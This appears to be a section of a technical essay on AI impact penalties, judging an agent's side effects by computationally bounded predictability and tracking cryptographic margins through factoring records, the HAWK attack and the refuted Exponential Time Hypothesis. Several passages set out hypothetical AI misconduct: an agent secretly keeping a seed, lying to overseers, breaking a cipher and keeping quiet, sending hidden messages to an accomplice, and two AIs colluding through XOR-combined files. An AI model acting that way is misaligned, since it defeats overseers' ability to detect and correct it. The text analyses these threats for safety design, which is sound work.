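The same four levels could apply to an agent's forecasts of its own side effects, although Dwork and colleagues don't propose this. In the example of the AI that secretly kept the seed of the hospital's file, overseers who see only the file find nothing wrong. If they can ask the AI which treatment the next patient will get, and it answers honestly, they soon notice that it is always right. If it lies, they need access to its code or internal state, as in the earlier proposal to give tests a record of what the agent knows.

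Dwork and colleagues warn that their methods can produce a predictor that passes every test but is wrong in ways no efficient inspection can detect. The guarantee is also an average over cases, so with ε = 0.01 the predictor may be completely wrong about 1% of them. This may be acceptable when patients arrive by chance, but an agent that searches for loopholes could choose its actions from that 1% every time.

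The method works best for a single yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a valley floods. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025) extends it to outcomes of several bits, but the computation needed for the strongest version grows exponentially with the number of possible outcomes. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 combinations of answers, so nobody could apply this version to a full description of the world.

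New measurements can also reveal flaws in a predictor that used to pass. If doctors start to record a gene that affects survival, the 50% forecasts may immediately fail. Dwork and colleagues suggest continuing from the old predictor with the expanded files and a larger class of tests, and show that such improvements can force major revisions only a limited number of times. As instruments and tests improve, a safety criterion could be updated in the same way.

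### When one model finds no pattern

All these measures depend on the best predictor within some limit, so a trained model's failure to predict an effect is weak evidence that the effect is unpredictable. The model may instead be too small, badly trained or of the wrong kind.

Random-number generators provide a good check because their outputs look patternless but follow known rules. *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) describes networks that learned to continue sequences from linear congruential generators, a weak older kind that multiplies the previous number by one constant, adds another, and keeps the remainder after dividing by m. With m fixed, the networks succeeded on constants they had never seen, for values of m up to 2³², by learning the factors of m and working with the digits of each number. When m was also new to them, they succeeded only up to 2¹⁶.

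Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, used a harder family of generators, which scramble their output by shifting, rotating and discarding bits. Their networks, with up to 50 million parameters and five billion training tokens, predicted new sequences in tasks that published attacks could not solve. An overseer relying on those attacks, or on a smaller network, would have judged the sequences random.

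The experiments stopped at m = 2²², and the number of values a network had to see before it could predict the next one grew with the square root of m. Ignoring constants, that is about 2,000 values at 2²², and it would be about four billion at 2⁶⁴ if the trend continued. So the result doesn't show that larger generators are easy to predict, but a trend like this is also a poor guarantee that they are hard. For ordinary text, Finzi and colleagues estimate that, while computing power is scarce, the avoidable part of the entropy falls smoothly, by about 15% for every tenfold increase in computing power. With rule 54, by contrast, a new way of predicting made the total drop suddenly.

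The choice of model also creates a conflict of interest, because a developer who wants an agent's effects to look unpredictable can test them with a weak model or stop training it early. At a minimum, overseers should try several kinds of predictor, including direct simulation wherever they know the rules, and give them at least as much computing time as the agent has. They could also refuse to excuse an effect until someone explains why it should be unpredictable, such as a missing measurement or the need to break a well-studied cipher. Nobody could give such an explanation for rule 30 over 48 steps.

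## Factoring, HAWK and the Exponential Time Hypothesis: when the limits of prediction move

An overseer who excuses an effect because foreseeing it would require breaking a cipher is assuming that nobody can break the cipher. That assumption can fail because computers get faster or because somebody finds a better method. Faster computers have reduced the security of ciphers modestly and fairly steadily, while better methods have sometimes reduced it as much in a few days as faster computers would in decades.

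### Why an excuse can expire

Take two limits on computing steps, t and a larger one, t′. Every test that finishes within t steps also finishes within t′, so the larger limit allows all the same tests and perhaps some new ones. The best test in the larger set is at least as good as the best in the smaller set:

Δₜ(P, Q) ≤ Δₜ′(P, Q) ≤ Δ(P, Q)

The bounded distance therefore never falls as t rises. For outcomes of n bits, it eventually equals the statistical distance, because a test can contain a table of all 2ⁿ outcomes and answer "yes" to those that are more likely under P. About n × 2ⁿ steps are enough, even if we count the length of the table. So if a criterion allows a distance of up to ε and the statistical distance is larger than that, the excuse stops applying at some value of t and doesn't apply at any larger value. If the statistical distance is below ε, the excuse applies for every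 t.

For a fixed t, a discovery corrects people's estimate of Δₜ but doesn't change Δₜ itself, because the maximum already includes tests that nobody has thought of. In their statement of 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI write that the weaknesses their models found in internet cryptography "have always existed". Under the definition, an agent that had used those weaknesses in 2020 would have caused a foreseeable effect, although every overseer at the time would have excused the agent.

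### Counting the margin in bits

We can measure how safe an excuse is by its *margin*:

margin = log₂(steps the best known attack needs) − log₂(steps a reasoner can take)

A reasoner who can try 2⁶⁰ seeds is 68 bits short of being able to try every 128-bit seed. Each doubling of computing power reduces this margin by one bit. A million is just under 2²⁰, so a million-fold increase removes about 20 bits and leaves about 48. If computing power doubled every year, the margin would last 68 years.

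A better attack than trying every seed reduces the first term of the formula, and nothing limits how much it can remove at once.

### Factoring since 1977

Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented the RSA cipher in 1977. It uses a public number N that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone can encrypt a message with N, but the only known general way to read the message is to find the primes. That August, Martin Gardner challenged readers of his *Scientific American* column to decrypt a message whose N, now called RSA-129, had 129 digits. He reported Rivest's estimate that factoring a number of about this size would take 40 quadrillion years.

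In April 1994, 17 years after the challenge was published, some 600 volunteers working over the internet finished factoring RSA-129. The decrypted message read "The Magic Words are Squeamish Ossifrage". If an AI had sent an accomplice instructions encrypted under this N in 1977, the instructions would have looked like noise to every investigator until 1994.

Most of the lost margin had never existed. In their 1978 paper on the cipher, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman gave a formula for the number of steps that the best factoring method they knew would take:

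e^√(ln N × ln ln N)

For RSA-129, the formula gives about 6 × 10¹⁷ steps, or 20,000 years at a million steps a second. The volunteers used the equivalent of about 5,000 years at a million instructions a second. If we count an instruction as a step, the formula's result was about four times the actual work, and the famous estimate was two trillion times the formula's result. A mistake in the estimate therefore accounts for 41 of the 43 bits between the estimate and the actual work.

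The volunteers used a method called the quadratic sieve, whose running time follows roughly the same formula. *Factorization of RSA-130* (1996) describes how a newer method, the number field sieve, factored a 130-digit number two years later with a fraction of the computer time. Its running time is roughly

e^(1.923 × (ln N)^⅓ × (ln ln N)^⅔)

The cube root grows more slowly than the square root, so the new method saves more on longer numbers. The formulas leave out lower-order terms, so the differences in this table are more informative than the figures themselves:

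| Length of N | Steps, quadratic sieve | Steps, number field sieve |
|---|---|---|
| 426 bits (RSA-129) | 2⁵⁹ | 2⁵⁹ |
| 896 bits | 2⁹¹ | 2⁸² |
| 2,048 bits (common in practice) | 2¹⁴⁶ | 2¹¹⁷ |

A cautious designer who chose a 2,048-bit modulus when the quadratic sieve was the best factoring method would have lost 29 bits of security margin to the number field sieve, a larger loss than a million-fold increase in computing power would have caused.

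The 2026 records came from engineering. According to Gudipati (2026), in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, Eric Lu factored the 862-bit RSA-260 on 3 September 2026, breaking the record that the 829-bit RSA-250 had held since February 2020. *New RSA number factored* equates an 862-bit RSA key with a 74-bit key for an ordinary cipher. On 19 September, Stephen Weis factored an 896-bit number with Anthropic's model Claude and published the two primes in *RSA-896*. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports that Weis used idle graphics processors (GPUs). Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on them, and the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*.

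By the number field sieve formula, RSA-896 takes only about seven times as much work as RSA-250, so the record advanced by less than three bits of work in six and a half years. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a site that tracks these records, estimates that a 2,048-bit number is about 3.5 × 10¹⁰ times harder to factor than RSA-896, a gap of 35 bits. Factoring one would take about a trillion GPU-years at the efficiency of the September run.

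A large quantum computer would remove nearly all of that margin. Peter Shor found the algorithm in 1994. To factor 21, pick a number such as 2 and look at the remainders of its powers after division by 21:

2, 4, 8, 16, 11, 1, 2, 4, …

The remainders of the powers of 2 when divided by 21 repeat every six steps. Half of six is three, and 2³ = 8. One less than 8 is 7, which divides 21, and one more is 9, which shares the factor 3 with 21. So 21 = 3 × 7. (If the period is odd or the factors come out trivial, the algorithm starts again with another number.) When the number to be factored, N, is long, an ordinary computer has no known fast way to find the period, but a quantum computer can put many powers into superposition and turn their repetition into a measurable frequency. The number of steps it needs grows roughly with the cube of N's length, so doubling the length multiplies the work by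 only about eight.

According to *Is RSA broken?*, 21 is still the largest number that quantum hardware has factored with Shor's algorithm, and a 2025 estimate is that factoring a 2,048-bit number would take under a million error-prone qubits. A criterion based on bounded distance therefore has to specify what kind of machine takes the t steps. This matters even for brute-force search, where Grover's quantum algorithm needs only about the square root of the usual number of tries, so finding a 128-bit seed would take about 2⁶⁴ quantum steps.

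### HAWK and the 60-hour attack

HAWK, developed by a team that included researchers at Leiden, is a method for signing digital messages that should resist quantum computers (Leiden University, *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, 2026). Its security relies on the difficulty of a problem about *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The problem is to find the transformation that turns one description of a lattice into another description of the same lattice. HAWK had survived two years of expert review in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency.

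Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos Preview took 60 hours and about $100,000 to improve on the best known attack on HAWK. Mathematicians had already proved that an attacker who could efficiently find certain hidden symmetries of a lattice could exploit them. The model found such a symmetry in HAWK's lattice. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. At one nanosecond per step, the time would fall from 585 years to less than five minutes.

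The attack removes 26 bits of security, as much as 26 years of annual doubling in computing power would. It is still exponential, and HAWK's larger keys remain infeasible to break. Ivezic reports that doubling the key size would restore the original security but remove much of what made HAWK attractive, and that its designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

The model could easily have seemed unable to make this discovery. Two copies of it investigated the crucial idea, and one rejected it as infeasible before the other made it work. In a second project, on a weakened version of the cipher AES with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten, the model at first said there was nothing easy to find. The researcher, who was not an expert in cryptography, sent a few messages urging it to look for something new, and several days later it had an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best.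 An overseer who asked the same model whether AES had undiscovered weaknesses, and stopped at its first answer, would have recorded that it failed to find any.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a much more famous assumption, failed in October 2026, with almost no practical effect. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true-or-false values satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition, such as "x or y or not z", has at most three variables. With n variables, trying every choice takes 2ⁿ attempts. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured in 1999 that, for some constant c > 0, possibly tiny, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on its hardest inputs.

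OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm that even counts the solutions. For m conditions of any fixed length, Computational Complexity gives its running time as

(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √log n)

Dividing the exponent by n leaves log log n / √log n, up to a constant. This shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any c, but extremely slowly. With base-2 logarithms and the constant left out, it is 0.97 for a million variables, 0.43 for 2⁴⁰⁰ variables and 0.13 for 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

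Anthropic published a separate refutation that month, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and the algorithm's structure explains the slow decline. It turns the formula into a network of K nodes, each linked to all the others, and replaces a hard sum over the whole network with many easier sums over merged groups of nodes. It then repeats this step on the merged network. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains that each level of the recursion squares the number of nodes and multiplies the exponent per bit by a constant factor, which is 1/√2 with the best components in Anthropic's paper. Squaring K doubles log K, so the exponent falls in proportion to 1/√log K. Making it ten times smaller requires a log K a hundred times larger.

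Majdoddin improved the algorithm and then calculated when it would overtake the best existing methods. In an easy case, with as many conditions as variables, this happens at about 2⁴²⁰ conditions, while the observable universe contains about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. For 3-SAT in general, it happens when the number of variables reaches an estimated 2 to the power of 8.6 billion. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on all inputs with fewer than 2¹³¹'⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions. Lance Fortnow predicts on the blog Computational Complexity that no version of the method will ever beat the programs that engineers already use for such problems.

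### What the refutation means for inverting functions

The refutation does say something about one-way functions, because anyone can rewrite the task of inverting a function as a 3-SAT problem. Suppose a circuit of s logic gates, each with at most two inputs, computes f from n input bits. Given an output y, we look for an x with f(x) = y:

1. Introduce one variable for each input bit and one for each gate, n + s in total.

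2. For each gate, write conditions that force its variable to have the right value. An AND gate with inputs a and b and output c needs three: "not a or not b or c", "a or not c" and "b or not c". Four conditions are enough for any gate with two inputs, one for each row of its truth table.

3. Fix the variables of the output gates to the bits of y. Some choice of values now satisfies every condition exactly when some x has f(x) = y.

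4. Use the 3-SAT algorithm to find x one bit at a time, by the same procedure that would invert functions if P = NP.

If f has a *linear-size* circuit, meaning that s is at most Cn for some constant C, the formula has at most (C + 1)n variables. The constant factor doesn't matter, so the procedure takes 2^o(n) steps, where o(n) stands for anything that grows more slowly than n. For any constant c > 0, inverting a function with linear-size circuits, or finding the seed of a generator with such circuits, therefore takes fewer than 2^(cn) steps once n is large enough. Each extra bit of seed still makes the search harder, but in the long run it adds less than any fixed fraction of a bit of security.

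The argument fails when the circuit is only slightly larger. With n log n gates, the formula has about n log n variables, and the exponent becomes roughly n × √log n × log log n, which is worse than trying all 2ⁿ inputs. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes the same barrier for several problems about networks, whose natural formulas also need about n log n variables. A real cipher such as AES has tens of thousands of gates for a 128-bit key, so searching the keys directly is far faster than solving the formula.

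Polynomial-time attacks are even further away. A running time of nᵏ equals 2^(k log n), and the new exponent, n log log n / √log n, eventually exceeds n⁰·⁹⁹, let alone k log n. The definition of a one-way function rules out only polynomial-time attackers, so the refutation doesn't contradict the existence of one-way functions. It also doesn't settle P versus NP, which concerns polynomial time. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026), Fortnow tells new readers not to expect AI to settle P versus NP soon.

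*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) replaces the failed hypothesis with the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which says that no algorithm solves problems of this type, with an input of length L, in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps for any ε > 0. The new algorithms are consistent with it. Many theorems that assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis still hold under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, with slightly smaller exponents. For example, for 3-SAT on planar formulas, the Exponential Time Hypothesis ruled out algorithms with exponents that grow more slowly than √n, while the Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out exponents of n^(½−ε). A safety case built on an unproved assumption could likewise specify in advance which weaker assumption it would fall back on and how much of its margin would remain.

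### A break after the action, and a break before it

Suppose an agent chooses a setting on the panel of switches and lamps without knowing the panel's key, the floodgate opens, and ten years later somebody breaks the panel's cipher. Investigators can now recover the key from old records and show that this setting was bound to open the gate. But to cause the flood deliberately, the agent would have had to run the attack before touching the switches, and it didn't have the attack then. The later break therefore gives no reason to think that it aimed for a flood. The date of the action determines which computations count, as the deadline does for a logical inductor's prices.

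A later break can still do damage through whatever the agent left behind, so the margin has to last as long as that remains in use. Suppose the hospital keeps using the AI's pseudorandom file, whose seed no longer exists, for 15 years. If somebody breaks the generator in year ten, they can work out the rest of the file from the assignments so far and predict each new patient's treatment. The AI's original action had no foreseeable effect on the patients, but leaving the file in use after the break would have one.

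The danger is that an agent could find the attack before its designers do. If the agent at the panel discovered how to recover an AES key from a handful of trials, it could open the floodgate whenever it liked, while designers who trusted AES would put the chance at one in a million and call the flood an accident. A second flood would make them suspicious, since they would put the chance of two in a row at one in a trillion. But if the agent instead sent an accomplice a message that looked random, observers would have no unlikely events to count.

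Models have already found such results before the public knew of them. According to Anthropic, one of its internal models found the core of its 3-SAT algorithm on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI announced that the hypothesis was false. Anthropic and OpenAI reported the weaknesses in internet cryptography to the US government and are hurrying to move their own systems to other ciphers by mid-2027. But for some time a model and a few researchers knew of them while almost all other designers left them out of their estimates. In these cases people had asked the models to look, and the models told them what they found. If an impact penalty holds an agent back only because everyone believes a cipher is secure, the agent would have a reason to break the cipher and keep quiet about it.

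Giving the tests a record of the agent's internal state would help in principle, but a stored attack would be as hard to recognise in that record as a stored key would be.

### Stronger tests and larger margins

Overseers can allow the tests more computation than the agent has. If the agent has an hour to plan, and investigators have a year and a thousand times as many computers, the investigators can take about 8.8 million times as many steps, an advantage of 23 bits. The attack on HAWK-256 saved 26 bits, more than that advantage. Nobody can run a test of 2¹⁰⁰ steps, so if the designers set t that high, they would have to judge Δₜ from the best attacks they knew, and an agent with a better attack would exploit that weakness in their judgement.

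A large margin leaves room for such surprises. The following losses give some idea of how large it should be:

| Change | Bits of margin lost |
|---|---|
| New attack on seven-round AES | 8 to 10 |
| A million-fold growth in computing power | 20 |
| New attack on HAWK-256 | 26 |
| The number field sieve, for a 2,048-bit number | 29 |
| New attack on LEA, a lightweight cipher, with 13 of its 24 rounds | About 44 |
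| Grover's quantum search, for a 128-bit seed | 64 |
| Refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | None at any size that a computer can store |

The LEA figure compares the 2⁸⁶ steps that earlier attacks needed with the hour that Anthropic says its attack takes on a desktop computer, assuming a billion steps a second. Both this figure and the AES one are for weakened ciphers that nobody uses, and the full versions have not been broken.

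A generator with a 256-bit seed would have remained secure despite every loss in the table, and it takes little more computation to run than one with a 128-bit seed. But no practical seed length helps against an attack like Shor's. Another NIST candidate, SIKE, was broken completely, by an attack that Anthropic describes as taking an hour on a laptop.

Designers can guard against the failure of one mathematical assumption by combining two generators that rest on different assumptions. The generators, G₁ and G₂, use independent seeds, and their outputs are combined bit by bit with "exclusive or", which gives 1 when the two bits differ. If a test could distinguish the result from random bits, an attacker could use it to distinguish G₁'s output from random bits too. The attacker would combine the string in question with a fresh output of G₂ and run the test, which works because a random string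 stays random after the combination. The same argument applies to G₂, so an attacker has to break both generators.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, gives similar advice in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Anthropic had announced a quantum attack on some problems about structured lattices, which several of NIST's new standards use. The attack's running time is quasi-polynomial, so longer keys add much less security than cryptographers had thought. At the standards' key sizes, the attack takes vastly more computation than older attacks that are themselves infeasible. The panel still expects improvements to the attack, and recommends using the highest security level each application can support, combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and building systems so that engineers can replace a scheme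 quickly.

All this advice is for people who build the unpredictable system themselves and can lengthen a key or combine two independent schemes. Nobody can make changes like these to an aquifer or an economy, so the margin for effects on them isn't chosen, and usually nobody has tried to measure it.

### True randomness and Nisan's generators

Physical randomness removes the need for a computational assumption. Instead of a keyed function, the panel's maker could toss 128 coins whenever someone tries a new setting, and record the result so that the same setting always gives the same lamps. A thousand new settings would take 128,000 tosses. The error term ε in the earlier bounds on the agent's success is then exactly zero, however much computing power the agent has.

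The designers then have to trust that the coins are random, and keep the record of past tosses away from the agent if it isn't supposed to know them. An agent that generates a random file and keeps a copy is as dangerous as one that keeps a seed. Trial and error also works just as well on a truly random panel. But no future algorithm can undermine the excuse that the agent couldn't predict the tosses.

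Noam Nisan found a compromise around 1990: generators that need only a short seed and no unproved assumption, but fool only weak tests. One of them fools every test that reads the string once, in order, and can remember only a limited number of bits. The seed is a block x, somewhat longer than the test's memory, and a few randomly chosen *hash functions*, simple scrambling rules such as h(x) = ax + b in a suitable arithmetic. With two of them, the output is

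x, h₁(x), h₂(x), h₁(h₂(x))

Each additional hash function doubles the number of blocks by repeating the whole pattern with a scrambled starting block. Twenty functions turn a seed of 41 blocks into more than a million blocks. The generator works because a test has kept little information about the first half of the output by the time it reaches the second, and the hashed block looks nearly independent of that information.

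Counting a million events takes only 20 bits of memory. If a hospital used such a generator to assign patients to treatments, the number of deaths under each treatment would provably be almost the same as with true randomness, even if P = NP. This holds as long as each patient's response doesn't depend on other patients' assignments and the count reads the file in order.

A test with enough memory for six blocks breaks the generator easily. The first four blocks are x, ax + b, y and ay + b, which are almost always enough to solve for a and b. The test can then compute the sixth block from the fifth. Any agent with a laptop's memory could do the same, so the proof covers chance patterns that might distort the hospital's statistics, but not an agent that wants to steer them.

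Another of Nisan's generators fools *constant-depth circuits*, whose number of layers of gates doesn't grow with the input. Each output bit is the parity of a selected group of seed bits, and any two groups overlap only slightly. Constant-depth circuits can't compute the parity of a long string, or tell whether most of its bits are 1, unless they are enormous. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover even a test that counts deaths. A test that can compute parities breaks the generator, because once there are more output bits than seed bits, some group of output bits always has even parity.

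A major result in 2026 concerned tests with little memory. An OpenAI manuscript shows how to remove the randomness from every algorithm whose memory grows only with the logarithm of its input size, so such algorithms never need random bits. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) lists the manuscript among the October results, and its *Complexity and Lean* (2026) mentions a formal proof. The result doesn't extend Nisan's protection to tests with more memory, which are the ones a capable agent would run.

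### Checking an agent against the criterion

Once the designers have chosen t and ε, exposing an agent that breaks the limit can be easy, because one good test is enough. If overseers can simulate the world with and without the agent's action, they can tell from around 10,000 runs of each whether a given test has an advantage of several hundredths.

Clearing an agent requires ruling out every test. Even if the tests are limited to 100-gate circuits that read a 256-bit outcome, there are about 2²¹⁰⁰ circuit descriptions, because each gate can take its two inputs from about 350 places and apply any of 16 operations. Nobody can try them all, and a general proof that none works may be out of reach, since proving the corresponding claim for a pseudorandom generator would settle P versus NP.

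Even an agent whose program is fully known can be hard to check for safety. In *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) study agents that repeatedly have a computer run programs and read the results. They ask whether such an agent will ever run a program equivalent to a known dangerous one. For example, an agent might run a harmless program p and, if p ever finishes, run the dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent is safe means predicting whether p finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every program.

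Limits on the agent's context, running time and the size of the numbers it handles make the question answerable in principle. Franco and Gershenson show that it is then *PSPACE-complete*, which means it is at least as hard as every other problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This class, PSPACE, contains NP, so a polynomial-time method for checking all such agents would prove that P = NP.

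They don't discuss bounded distance, but the same difficulty applies to it. Suppose an agent opens a floodgate exactly when it would have run the dangerous program, and the gate stays shut in the baseline. Checking whether the gate is open is a trivial test, so the bounded distance is 1 if the agent is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. Any method that calculates the distance for every agent of this type can therefore solve the PSPACE-complete problem.

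Unless P = NP, the result rules out an efficient checker that is correct for every agent. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't prevent designers from verifying a particular agent, or from building only agents with a structure simple enough to check. The attack on seven-round AES shows that checking can also be slow in practice. The model found the attack in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it worked.

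Franco and Gershenson emphasise that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together, so checking agents one at a time isn't enough either. Bounded distance has the same problem. Suppose one AI replaces a file of random bits with another random string r, and a second AI, which knows r, replaces a different random file with the exclusive or of r and a secret message. Each file is perfectly random on its own, so even an ideal reasoner who examined only one would find no change. But anyone who takes the exclusive or of the two files can read the message.
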